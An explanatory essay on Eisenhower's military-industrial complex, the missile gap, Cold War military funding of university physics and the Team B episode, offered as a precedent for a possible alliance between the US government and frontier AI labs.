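# The military-industrial complex as a precedent for an alliance between the US government and frontier AI labs

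## Eisenhower's warning and how an arms industry can influence policy

The military-industrial complex is a name for the armed forces, the companies that supply them and the politicians who fund them, seen as a group with a shared interest in military spending. Dwight D. Eisenhower, a former general and US president from 1953 to 1961, popularized the phrase in his televised farewell address on 17 January 1961. It is now the usual term for the worry that people whose livelihoods depend on military spending also help decide how much is spent. President Joe Biden adapted it in his own farewell address in January 2025, warning of a "tech-industrial complex" that could pose dangers for the country.

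Some writers on AI policy treat the military-industrial complex as a guide to how relations may develop between the US government and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They expect a state-lab alliance, a lasting coalition in which the government relies on a few labs for military and economic strength, the labs rely on the government for contracts and favorable rules, and both pursue American dominance in AI. They fear this alliance would resist restraint, meaning limits on one's own weapons or AI, whether by treaty, by law or by unilateral decision. A limit would reduce the labs' revenue and deprive officials of an advantage over rival countries, and the labs would also supply much of the expert advice on whether the limit was necessary. How far the American record supports that fear depends on how much arms suppliers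 changed policy.

### What Eisenhower said

Eisenhower told viewers that the United States had no arms industry until the Second World War. Manufacturers of civilian goods switched to weapons when a war required it. By 1961 the country had a permanent arms industry, three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he asks citizens to guard against "unwarranted influence" by this combination of the military and arms manufacturers.

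Popular retellings tend to leave out that Eisenhower also called the arms industry necessary. He spoke of an "imperative need" for it because nuclear war would leave no time to convert factories. He neither proposed dismantling it nor accused anyone of a plot. The influence he feared could be "sought or unsought", since a town that depends on an aircraft plant, or an officer who sincerely wants a better missile, can push policy in the same direction as a paid lobbyist.

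Eisenhower then turned to a second danger. Research had become so expensive that the federal government paid for a growing share of it, and he worried that this money would come to dominate scholars. He also saw the opposite risk, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Near the end, he called disarmament a continuing imperative and admitted he was disappointed by how little he had achieved on it.

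### From the Korean War to the speech

Watts (2008), in *The US Defense Industrial Base*, argues that two events made a large peacetime arms industry more or less unavoidable for a country set on leading the non-communist world. The first was the start of the Cold War in the late 1940s, with the American strategy of containing Soviet power. The second was North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950, which set off the large increases in military spending that the strategist Paul Nitze had called for two months earlier. The United States had demobilized quickly after 1945, but Eisenhower chose not to do so again after the Korean armistice of 1953.

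Eisenhower had helped to build the military-industrial complex he warned about. As Army chief of staff in 1946, he urged close ties between the Army, scientists, industry and the universities in a memorandum reprinted in Marcy's *Generals over the White House*. As president, he adopted the "New Look", a policy of relying on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union at a cost the economy could bear for decades. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 history of his presidency, finds that his unease was chiefly about money and began well before 1961. Harold Stassen, who served in the administration, later recalled him saying at a meeting with the military chiefs in December 1954 that if the military and industry leaders ever teamed up, "they can dictate the whole country."

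Work on Eisenhower's farewell address began in May 1959, when Malcolm Moos, the chief speechwriter, recorded in a memo that the president hoped to give Congress a ten-minute address before leaving office. Hess, who worked on the same small team, quotes the memo and recalls the drafting in *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*. The central idea came on 31 October 1960, when Ralph Williams, a naval officer on the speechwriting staff, proposed a passage on the country's new permanent war industry and on the generals who retired early to take jobs in it. Moos was receptive. He had noticed the many weapons advertisements in the aerospace magazines that a naval aide left in his office, and a former student of his was studying retired officers who had become defense executives.

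Williams remembered writing "war-based industrial complex" and later changing "war-based" to "military". The Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address* (2010) reports that drafts found decades later in Moos's boathouse use "military" from the first version. On 30 December the president's brother Milton Eisenhower, who ran Johns Hopkins University, dictated a new opening that turned the speech to Congress into a broadcast to the public. He also added the hope that an alert citizenry could keep the complex in check. In a later draft, Moos added "whether sought or unsought" so that nobody would hear a charge of deliberate subversion. Later drafts omitted Williams's point about generals taking industry jobs. No surviving draft blames Congress, although Eisenhower did so in his memoirs four years later.

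### The missile gap

The episode freshest in Eisenhower's mind was the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. It grew out of an earlier mistake about aircraft, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, estimated how many the factory could build, and forecast a fleet of around 500. CIA analysts then found from tail numbers in photographs that the planes were numbered in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the factory was building about half as many bombers as the forecast required.

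That correction had little effect, because the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the US intelligence agencies, adopted the new figure before the end of the year. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, reports that the estimate said the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles as early as mid-1960. Kaplan's dates for reaching that number are a year or more later.

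Newspapers and politicians took the numbers further. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop published a year-by-year comparison in which the Soviet lead widened to well over ten to one. Phillips, a retired brigadier general, repeated the comparison in a magazine article, *The Growing Missile Gap* (1959), and added a claim from the editor of the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that Soviet factories were making more than fifteen ICBMs a month. John F. Kennedy, running for president, said on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, points out a flaw in most such comparisons. Until January 1960 the official forecasts described what the Soviet Union could deploy, and critics compared that number with what the United States planned to deploy.

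A contractor also had a part in this. Thomas Lanphier was assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM. He had earlier worked for Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was now a Democratic senator with hopes of the presidency. In August 1958 Lanphier and Symington told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that the agency was undercounting Soviet missile tests. It had detected six, and an interagency committee checked and found no more. Lanphier objected that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six could not be right if the Soviets were about to field a hundred missiles. The test count did conflict with the forecast, but it was the forecast that was wrong, as Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to see over the following months.

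By 1960 the agencies openly disagreed. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list their rival forecasts, with the Air Force highest and the Army and Navy lowest. Spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter, but the Corona satellites could photograph enough. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photography of the country than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane, and over the next year one suspected site after another turned out to hold no ICBMs. The revised estimate of September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to a small fraction of what the agencies had expected. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that even the revised figure was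 too high.

| Date | Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate, in the CIA review | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| July 1958 | Alsop, in Phillips | 1,000 in 1961, against 70 American |
| 1960 | Air Force; CIA; Army and Navy, in the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* | 200; 150; 50 on launchers in mid-1961 |
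| September 1961 | Revised estimate, State Department | 10–25 launchers in place |
| Later knowledge | Day | 4 |

The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, before the Soviet Union did. According to the Arms Control Association article, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

The pattern of disagreement fits the services' budget interests well. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would own, while a small Soviet force left more money for the Army and the Navy. Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts, write that each service's positions in the estimates reflected its convictions about its share of the defense budget. But the Army's and Navy's estimates were also too high by a factor of ten, which hurt their own budget interests. The error common to everyone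 came from Soviet secrecy, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts, and the difficulty of proving that something does not exist. The CIA review concludes that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it.

### Channels of influence

Of the ways an arms company can influence policy, providing jobs takes the least effort. A weapons contract brings work to particular towns, and the members of Congress who represent them have reason to keep it there whatever they think of the weapon. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that each community with a plant or a base profits from the spending, and that this "constantly presses" on its representatives. Williams, whose recollections appear in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, said the Air Force of the late 1950s could count on a network of aerospace suppliers and members of Congress whose districts held the contracts. A company can strengthen the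 effect by spreading its subcontractors over many states.

Contractors also try to influence policy more deliberately, through lobbying and campaign donations. Their lobbyists argue for programs, draft amendments and supply friendly members of Congress with figures. Eisenhower thought these lobbyists existed because of the prospect of profit. Donations from executives and company political action committees help those members stay in office and make them more likely to take a contractor's call. The effect of donations is hard to determine because contractors mostly give to politicians who already favor military spending.

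Because expertise is scarce, the government often has to get it from people with a stake in the answer. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles, drawn from industry, universities and other parts of government. Thielmann notes that officials who want a technical judgment of a foreign weapon often hire a firm that could win the contract to counter it. Advice can be biased even when the advisers answer honestly. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute sponsored by the Air Force, believed they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles. From 1959 on they saw only Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies were predicting 50.

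The revolving door is the movement of people between government offices and the companies those offices buy from or regulate, and it connects the other channels. Days after the farewell address, Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* reported that the 100 leading defense contractors employed 726 former high-ranking officers. These officers know what the services want and whom to ask. Hoping for a job with a company may also affect how an officer judges its work while he is still in government. Lanphier had useful connections of this kind. Before he joined Convair, he had been a celebrated wartime pilot, an aide to the secretary of the Air Force and president of the Air Force Association.

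Threat inflation means describing an adversary as more dangerous than the evidence supports. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, repeatedly saw the president angered by articles and advertisements in the aerospace press that called for bigger weapons to meet a Soviet threat the writers had "conjured up". The day after his farewell address, Eisenhower complained to reporters that almost every magazine carried a picture of a Titan or an Atlas missile. Threat inflation also came from within the government. In the late 1950s, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, gave briefings on Soviet missiles supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, so photographs of empty fields could not disprove the claim. Similar disputes over Soviet strength arose in the 1970s with the Team B panel and the Committee on the Present Danger.

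### Theories of the complex, and a rival view

The political scientist Harold Lasswell raised similar concerns before Eisenhower did. In 1941 he described a "garrison state", in which a constant expectation of war makes specialists in violence the most powerful group in society and shapes the economy around their needs. Eisenhower used the phrase too, and he thought that unlimited military spending would destroy the freedom it was meant to protect.

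The sociologist C. Wright Mills had gone further in *The Power Elite* (1956), arguing that the people at the top of the corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch formed one circle, moved easily between each other's posts, and made the largest decisions with little check from Congress or voters. Critics of the Vietnam War later used "military-industrial complex" as if Eisenhower had meant the same thing, although he had included the words "sought or unsought" to prevent that reading.

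In a 1981 study of defense contracting, Gordon Adams described a narrower arrangement, the iron triangle, in which a government agency, the congressional committees that fund it and the companies it pays support one another and exclude outsiders. His is the easiest of these theories to check because it concerns particular programs and identifiable people. It better explains why a weapons program continues than why a country fears an enemy.

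On the rival view, military spending follows real threats and the choices of elected leaders, and contractors merely profit from it. Watts's history fits this view, since the Korean War preceded the permanent industry. Much of Eisenhower's record fits it too. He cut the Army's and Navy's shares of the budget over their chiefs' protests, and he doubted the missile gap from the start because he knew the earlier bomber gap had turned out not to exist. The Soviet threat was also real. The same September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs confirmed that 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers were ready, most of them within range of targets in Europe.

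According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the claims of a gap after Sputnik still forced Eisenhower to approve a larger defense budget than he thought necessary. Few presidents could have been better placed to refuse, because he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and had seen secret U-2 photographs that he could not show to his critics.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose that a company advertises a bomber, donates to the chairman of the relevant committee and hires a retired general, and Congress then buys the bomber. The company may have caused the purchase, or the Air Force may have wanted the bomber all along and the chairman may have agreed. An outsider would see the same meetings, payments and profits in either case. Firms also have good reason to back policies that are already winning, so even if contractors usually get what they lobby for, that is weaker evidence of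 their influence than it seems. Influence can also leave no trace of pressure, as when a senator protects a plant because everyone knows what its closure would do to the town.

Researchers have tried to get around this with statistical tests, but for a single episode four plain questions do much of the work:

1. Who wanted the policy first?
2. Who paid to promote it?
3. Who gained from it?
4. Would the outcome have differed without the suppliers?

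The third question is usually the easiest to answer, but its answer is the weakest evidence, because someone profits from almost every government decision. The fourth question matters most, and its answer is nearly always a judgment.

The demand for missiles that led to the missile gap scare began inside the government, with the Air Force, which wanted the missiles and whose intelligence staff produced the high forecasts. Aerospace companies paid for advertising, but the loudest public voices were a columnist and several Democratic politicians, who had their own reasons to embarrass a Republican president. The scare benefited the Air Force, missile makers such as Convair, Kennedy and, for as long as people believed his bluff, Khrushchev. It would probably have happened without the companies, though with less advertising, because the Soviet Union would still have tested a missile, launched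 a satellite and been closed to outsiders, and the United States would still have had an election. The buildup continued after the scare ended, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Satellites had long since shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, so a mistaken forecast cannot fully explain a force of that size.

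## Military money in American university science

When Eisenhower warned in 1961 that federal money might come to dominate scholars, American physicists had already depended on it for more than a decade. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020) cites figures from the historian Paul Forman showing that the military paid for 96 percent of academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Shares that high must include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons and paid for many of its particle accelerators. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang 2026) describes the Defense Department as the most important funder of university research in engineering and the physical sciences from 1945 to 1970.

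Universities supplied the military with knowledge and trained people, and officials also asked university scientists for advice. Unlike bomber contracts, this history therefore helps show whether funding changes what experts study and recommend.

### How wartime contracts became permanent

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities to develop radar and other weapons. The historian Roger Geiger explains that the contracts followed a principle of no loss and no gain, under which the government reimbursed a university's direct costs and added an allowance for overhead. Bush wanted a civilian agency to take over after the war, but Congress argued about who should control it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) did not open until 1950.

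In *Science after 1940*, a survey of historians' work on the period, Hashimoto (1998) describes how military agencies filled the gap. The most important was the Office of Naval Research. MIT turned its wartime radar laboratory into the Research Laboratory of Electronics, where physicists went on studying microwave devices with $600,000 a year from the Navy office and the Army. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) calls the arrangement "benign sponsorship", because the Navy respected academic freedom and let universities admit foreign students. Scientists wanted this sponsorship to continue even after the NSF existed. Lee DuBridge, who had directed the radar laboratory, thought the new foundation "wholly unsuitable" for large projects at large research centers.

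The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted trained physicists at least as much as their research. In 1948 its scientific advisers said one accelerator of the most powerful type would be enough, but according to Kaiser, the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. A 1951 memo proposed one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who were eager to use one, or about two new machines a year for as long as international tension lasted. In 1953, three quarters of the new physics PhDs whose training the AEC had supported went to work for it.

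After Sputnik, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), first for space technology and soon for more general research. Its grants were about ten times the size of the NSF's and went mostly to a few promising young professors at elite universities.

Physicists also helped create the demand for physicists. The scholars Nicholas DeWitt and Alexander Korol studied Soviet technical education in the 1950s, and DeWitt found that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as the United States. Both warned against simple comparisons. DeWitt's category included agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics, and Kaiser calculates that correcting for this shrinks the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. The caveats disappeared after Sputnik. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical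 Society, repeated the ratio without knowing how anyone had computed it. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the president's science advisory committee, urged Eisenhower to use the satellite as a pretext for closing the "manpower gap".

Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, with about $1 billion for students in fields it considered useful for defense. Professors, the suppliers in this case, had exaggerated the Soviet threat, much as other suppliers did in the dispute over missile tests in the same years. The professors probably did not decide the outcome alone, since supporters of federal aid to education had their own reasons to welcome claims of a Soviet lead.

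### MIT, Stanford and the firms around them

Leslie's history of the two universities is the standard case study. Understanding Society's review, *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), quotes his argument that military technologies defined the critical problems for a generation of American scientists and engineers, as well as what they studied, what they built and where they went to work.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed air defense radar using Whirlwind, an early digital computer that another part of the university was building. IBM later turned the technology into a profitable airline reservation system. The Instrumentation Laboratory, under Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. By the 1969 fiscal year, these two laboratories accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research, according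 to TIME's *Universities*. Teaching also drew on weapons work. Hashimoto cites John Slater's textbook *Microwave Electronics* as an example, and notes that universities reorganized departments to suit the research sponsors wanted.

Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory worked on military communications and on ways to jam an enemy's. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the university founded in 1946, is a clearer example of how contracts could determine an institution's work. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, writes that SRI was meant to help regional industry through commercial research. Companies did not bring in enough money, and the university had to advance it about $600,000. A new director then sought military contracts, though nobody in Washington had forced SRI to change its purpose, and revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million within a few years.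 By 1965 military contracts made up about 64 percent of SRI's income.

Frederick Terman, an engineering professor who became Stanford's provost, used the university's position to build an industry. He had taught William Hewlett and David Packard, and after the war he conceived the industrial park where their company built its buildings. In 1955 he encouraged William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, to locate a new firm near the campus. Terman wanted his faculty to learn about semiconductors from the firm, according to an appendix to a National Academies report, and James Gibbons, a junior professor who later became dean of engineering, worked there part-time. Fairchild Semiconductor followed in 1957. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces the name Silicon Valley to companies like Fairchild, which had defense contracts to make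 silicon semiconductors.

Critics of military research have cited the semiconductor industry as an example of waste. Bell Laboratories developed silicon transistors because the military needed parts that could survive heat and radiation, while Japanese firms concentrated on germanium, which was good enough for consumer goods. Hashimoto thinks "distortion" describes the military's effect on technology better than its effect on science, because military specifications often made products too expensive for civilian buyers. But silicon later became the standard material of the computer industry, so work done to meet the military's demanding requirements was sometimes useful to civilian industry as well.

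### Did the money change the science?

Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* argued that military patronage had redirected American physics. He wrote that physicists claimed their work was fundamental, while its value to their patrons was as a tool. He cited a comparison of atomic physics in the United States and Europe that found the American research more practical and more concerned with devices. Quantum electronics, the field in his title, produced the laser. According to an account in Physics Today, Charles Townes, one of the field's founders, was negotiating an Air Force contract when the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference on the technological uses of the new techniques. Townes's committee named the meeting "Quantum Electronics".

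Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, questioned whether there was a "true" physics for military money to distort. Some subjects, such as particle physics, follow their own logic toward a deeper account of nature, while others have always taken problems from technology, as fluid mechanics did from ships and aircraft. On this view, physicists kept their own aims and the military paid for them. ARPA's computing office fits this description. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* reports that its program managers left researchers to work largely on their own terms, and that those who built the early networks remembered this with pride. Their recollections are not neutral evidence, because few scientists want to remember themselves as having served someone else's purposes.

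Geiger objected that MIT and Stanford were unusual. One Pentagon program, Project THEMIS, distributed $94 million among 82 institutions from 1967 to 1971, and much of the military's support for general university programs did little to steer research. He also thought university science would have been far smaller without military money, and that this would have been a greater distortion. In *Defending Cold War Science*, the historian Audra Wolfe accepts that military funding had pervasive effects but finds that focusing on funding leads historians to study only the fields the military cared about. This approach also cannot explain why officials believed pure science would help win the Cold War.

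Comparing how researchers and sponsors described the same project could help distinguish between these views. In 1969 Stanford graduate students began to examine about a hundred of the university's Defense Department contracts. Leslie reports that professors described broad questions in basic science, while the contract monitors described military applications. The Army's chief scientist told the students that whether research counted as basic depended on who was looking at it. The mismatch fits Forman's charge of pretense, but it would also appear if professors wrote whatever the Pentagon wanted to read and then did the physics they liked.

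Before the war, American physics students had to discuss what quantum mechanics meant, but by the 1950s most of them learned to solve standard problems instead. One explanation, which follows from Forman's argument, is that practical patrons wanted practical physicists. Kaiser, who calls that argument "dollar determinism", found no connection between the style of a department's courses and where its students later took jobs. Course style was much more closely related to class size. Courses that kept the philosophical questions averaged about 13 students and devoted about 13 percent of their material to those questions, while courses that dropped them averaged 39 students and devoted less than 3 percent. In western Europe, where enrollments grew little, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections. Government money thus changed what physicists learned by crowding lecture rooms, without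 any official asking for the change.

The later decline in military funding is the most direct test of its influence. Gross and colleagues find that military funding of universities fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities then employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave for other work, often in industry. The American lead narrowed in the fields that the military had driven. These findings support Geiger on the size of the enterprise. They also support a modest version of Forman's thesis, because money that determines the size of each field influences the direction of science, even if physicists freely choose their research within a field.

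### Protest and the Mansfield Amendment

Opposition grew with the Vietnam War. At MIT, physics graduate students began planning a research stoppage for 4 March 1969. According to a book review on Bunk, a new faculty group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society, which greatly weakened the strike. The group's formation at MIT is evidence against the idea that military money silenced the scientists who depended on it.

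Students marched on the Instrumentation Laboratory in April, and a university panel recommended that the two special laboratories gradually take on civilian research and reduce secret military work. When MIT's governing board adopted a policy of refusing weapons contracts that autumn, Draper retired as director. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) reports his objection that civilian projects lacked funding and that some researchers would leave for better prospects. In May 1970 MIT decided to give up the laboratory, which contributed $5 million a year to the university's overhead, according to The Boston Globe (1971). On 1 July 1973 it became an independent nonprofit company named after Draper. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found that nuclear guidance systems still dominated its work years later and that many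 of its staff kept their connections with MIT.

Stanford's protests were more disruptive but had much the same result, with military research leaving the campus and continuing nearby. Radical students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969, and on 24 April the academic senate effectively banned classified research from the campus. SRI was the larger target, with $28.7 million in military contracts that year compared with the university's $16.4 million. Some protesters wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it to civilian work. The trustees instead made it independent without restrictions, to the relief of its staff. When another Stanford laboratory closed, 25 employees moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them.

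Congress had more effect on military research funding. In late 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. The amendment barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Mansfield objected that academic scientists had come to depend on the military for as much money as they got from the NSF. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* quotes his figures of $311 million from the Pentagon and $277 million from the NSF in the 1970 budget request. The Pentagon disputed the comparison because its total included applied and classified work. Mansfield wanted to cut the military figure to a quarter of the NSF's.

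The amendment's immediate effect was small. *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. These accounted for $8.8 million of that year's money, or about 2 percent of the research budget, and included a 14-year Navy study of tooth decay and a project on abstract mathematics. ARPA disqualified none of its projects. A year later Congress weakened the test to require only a "potential" military relationship, and left the judgment to the secretary of defense. Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* reports that Mansfield thought the revised version worse than having no amendment.

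Yet military funding kept falling for several years, so the wording of the law cannot be the main explanation for the decline. General budget cuts had begun before the amendment took effect. Officials also became more cautious. *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, in Physics Today, reported that in 1970 the Pentagon was applying the test to money that the law did not cover. According to figures in Physics Today, the NSF's budget rose by $16.2 million from 1969 to 1970, far too little to offset a $51.3 million fall in funds from the Pentagon, the AEC and NASA. In 1971 the American Institute of Physics registered 1,053 students looking for work and 53 job openings.

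Both sides had wanted the arrangement, taxpayers had paid for it, and universities had gained laboratories, students and prestige. But the universities could not keep the money once Congress and the public turned against the arrangement. Unlike aircraft companies, universities employed many people who wanted the contracts to end, and some physicists welcomed the amendment as a way to reduce military influence on their field.

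### Company money and the Genesis Mission

The Pentagon remains a large funder of universities, giving them $9 billion in 2023, about 1 percent of its budget, according to Defense One (2025). In AI, however, academics now depend heavily on companies. Training the most capable models costs more than a university can afford, so researchers who want to study them often need access, computing power or grants from the firms that own them.

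Public money is a limited alternative. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the NSF spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024 and that its overall funding has since dropped by a quarter. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) models the effects of the Trump administration's proposal to cut federal support for university research by 40 percent. One online analysis, *Federal Funding Dependency Varies Substantially by Research Field at R1 Universities*, estimates that business funding is growing in computer science and the life sciences and shrinking in several other fields. If physics is a guide, company money will affect AI research mainly by influencing which subjects grow and which students find support, and less through instructions to individual professors. Companies also have a power that the Navy lacked, because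 they own the AI systems that researchers want to study.

The federal government is also bringing AI companies into its own science. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI and share government data with universities and companies. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore that grew out of the University of California. On 18 December 2025, 24 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding to take part, as Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Such memorandums usually commit neither side to spend money. Unlike the Navy's contracts after 1945, which paid universities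 to do research for the government, the Genesis Mission offers companies government data and a role in how public laboratories do their research.

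## Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

After the missile gap turned out not to exist, American intelligence agencies underestimated Soviet missile forces. In 1964 they jointly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* traces the error to an assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The United States was already building more than 1,000 missiles for its own deterrent.

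The growth of Soviet forces strengthened the opponents of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979. Détente had produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in 1972, which restricted missile defenses and froze the number of missile launchers. Two groups gave its opponents a platform in 1976. Team B was a group of outsiders whom the government allowed to check the CIA's work. The Committee on the Present Danger was a private organization that campaigned for higher military spending. Neither had an arms manufacturer as an obvious sponsor, so they help show how much, if at all, a coalition against military restraint needs arms manufacturers.

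### The outside review

In August 1975 George Anderson, a retired admiral who chaired the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, proposed to President Gerald Ford that a second group of analysts compete with the official estimators. The Board was a panel of former officials, scientists and business executives. William Colby, the head of the CIA, persuaded it to first examine an estimate that was still being prepared. The Board found the estimate weak and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

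The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes this sequence and names the three Board members who led the effort: the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, Robert Galvin of Motorola, and John Foster, a former Pentagon research chief who had moved to the aerospace company TRW. Both companies sold to the military, so people from industry were involved from the start. Nothing in the Senate's account suggests that either company asked for the review.

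Board members helped choose three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another the strength of Soviet air defenses, and the third Soviet objectives. People usually mean the third panel when they say "Team B". Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Its members included the retired general Daniel Graham, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had called for rearmament in 1950, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official.

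Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organizers of the Pipes panel deliberately chose analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel had twelve weeks to answer a leading question, whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested.

### What the Pipes panel argued

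The panel worked from the same secret data as the CIA. It mainly accused the agency's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as Americans would in their place. American officials generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. The panel thought CIA analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. It said the analysts relied on data from satellites and other technical collection, and paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders and officers wrote about strategy.

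The panel concluded from those writings and Soviet conduct that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were seeking superiority in every branch of arms. It reasoned that superiority would be useful even in peacetime, because the United States would be less able to resist Soviet pressure elsewhere. The panel thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. Pipes later defended the panel's reasoning in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, pointing out that the United States had gained from nuclear superiority when Eisenhower pressed North Korea into an armistice in 1953.

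The panel also gave institutional reasons for the CIA's supposed misjudgments. Analysts knew that the White House was heavily committed to détente, and some panel members thought the civilian agencies toned down military intelligence out of rivalry. Analysts also judged each Soviet weapon separately and so missed their combined effect. The panel did not accuse anyone of writing conclusions on request.

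### The leak, the estimate and the Senate

Someone leaked the panel's conclusions to the press before the end of 1976. On 26 December the *New York Times* carried a claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. The Senate committee later called the claim incorrect and never found out who was responsible for the leaks.

The new estimate, dated 21 December, was harsher than earlier ones. The agencies judged that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better off than the United States after a nuclear war. The military services thought this too mild and wrote that Soviet leaders believed they could achieve such a capability. The State Department dissented because it thought the judgment too harsh. But the services had already been predicting a decisive shift in the Soviet Union's favor since 1974, and the CIA's own language had been hardening since 1973.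 Garthoff therefore considers Team B's direct effect small: it made some of the CIA's wording more equivocal and encouraged Air Force intelligence. In its 2025 reprint of the report, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) instead credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat.

The Senate committee reported on the procedure in February 1978 and declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It considered an outside review legitimate and praised the two technical panels, which had exchanged ideas productively with the CIA. But the members of the Pipes panel came from one part of the range of opinion, and in the committee's view this "predetermined" the result. The CIA had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents.

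Three senators added their own opinions. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates more pessimistic. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel investigating why past forecasts had failed should consist of people who had disagreed with them, just as a 1962 review of the missile gap would have needed people who had doubted the gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate.

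### The panel's claims against the record

Wallop's test is much easier to apply now that both governments have released records. Most of the outcomes below come from Garthoff. He was not neutral, since he had drafted estimates himself and later advised the American SALT delegation, but the numbers do not depend on his opinions.

| Team B's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
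| It would field a mobile missile defense system | It did not |
| It might convert its SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | It converted none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were not holding back its strategic forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed, and stayed low for about nine years |
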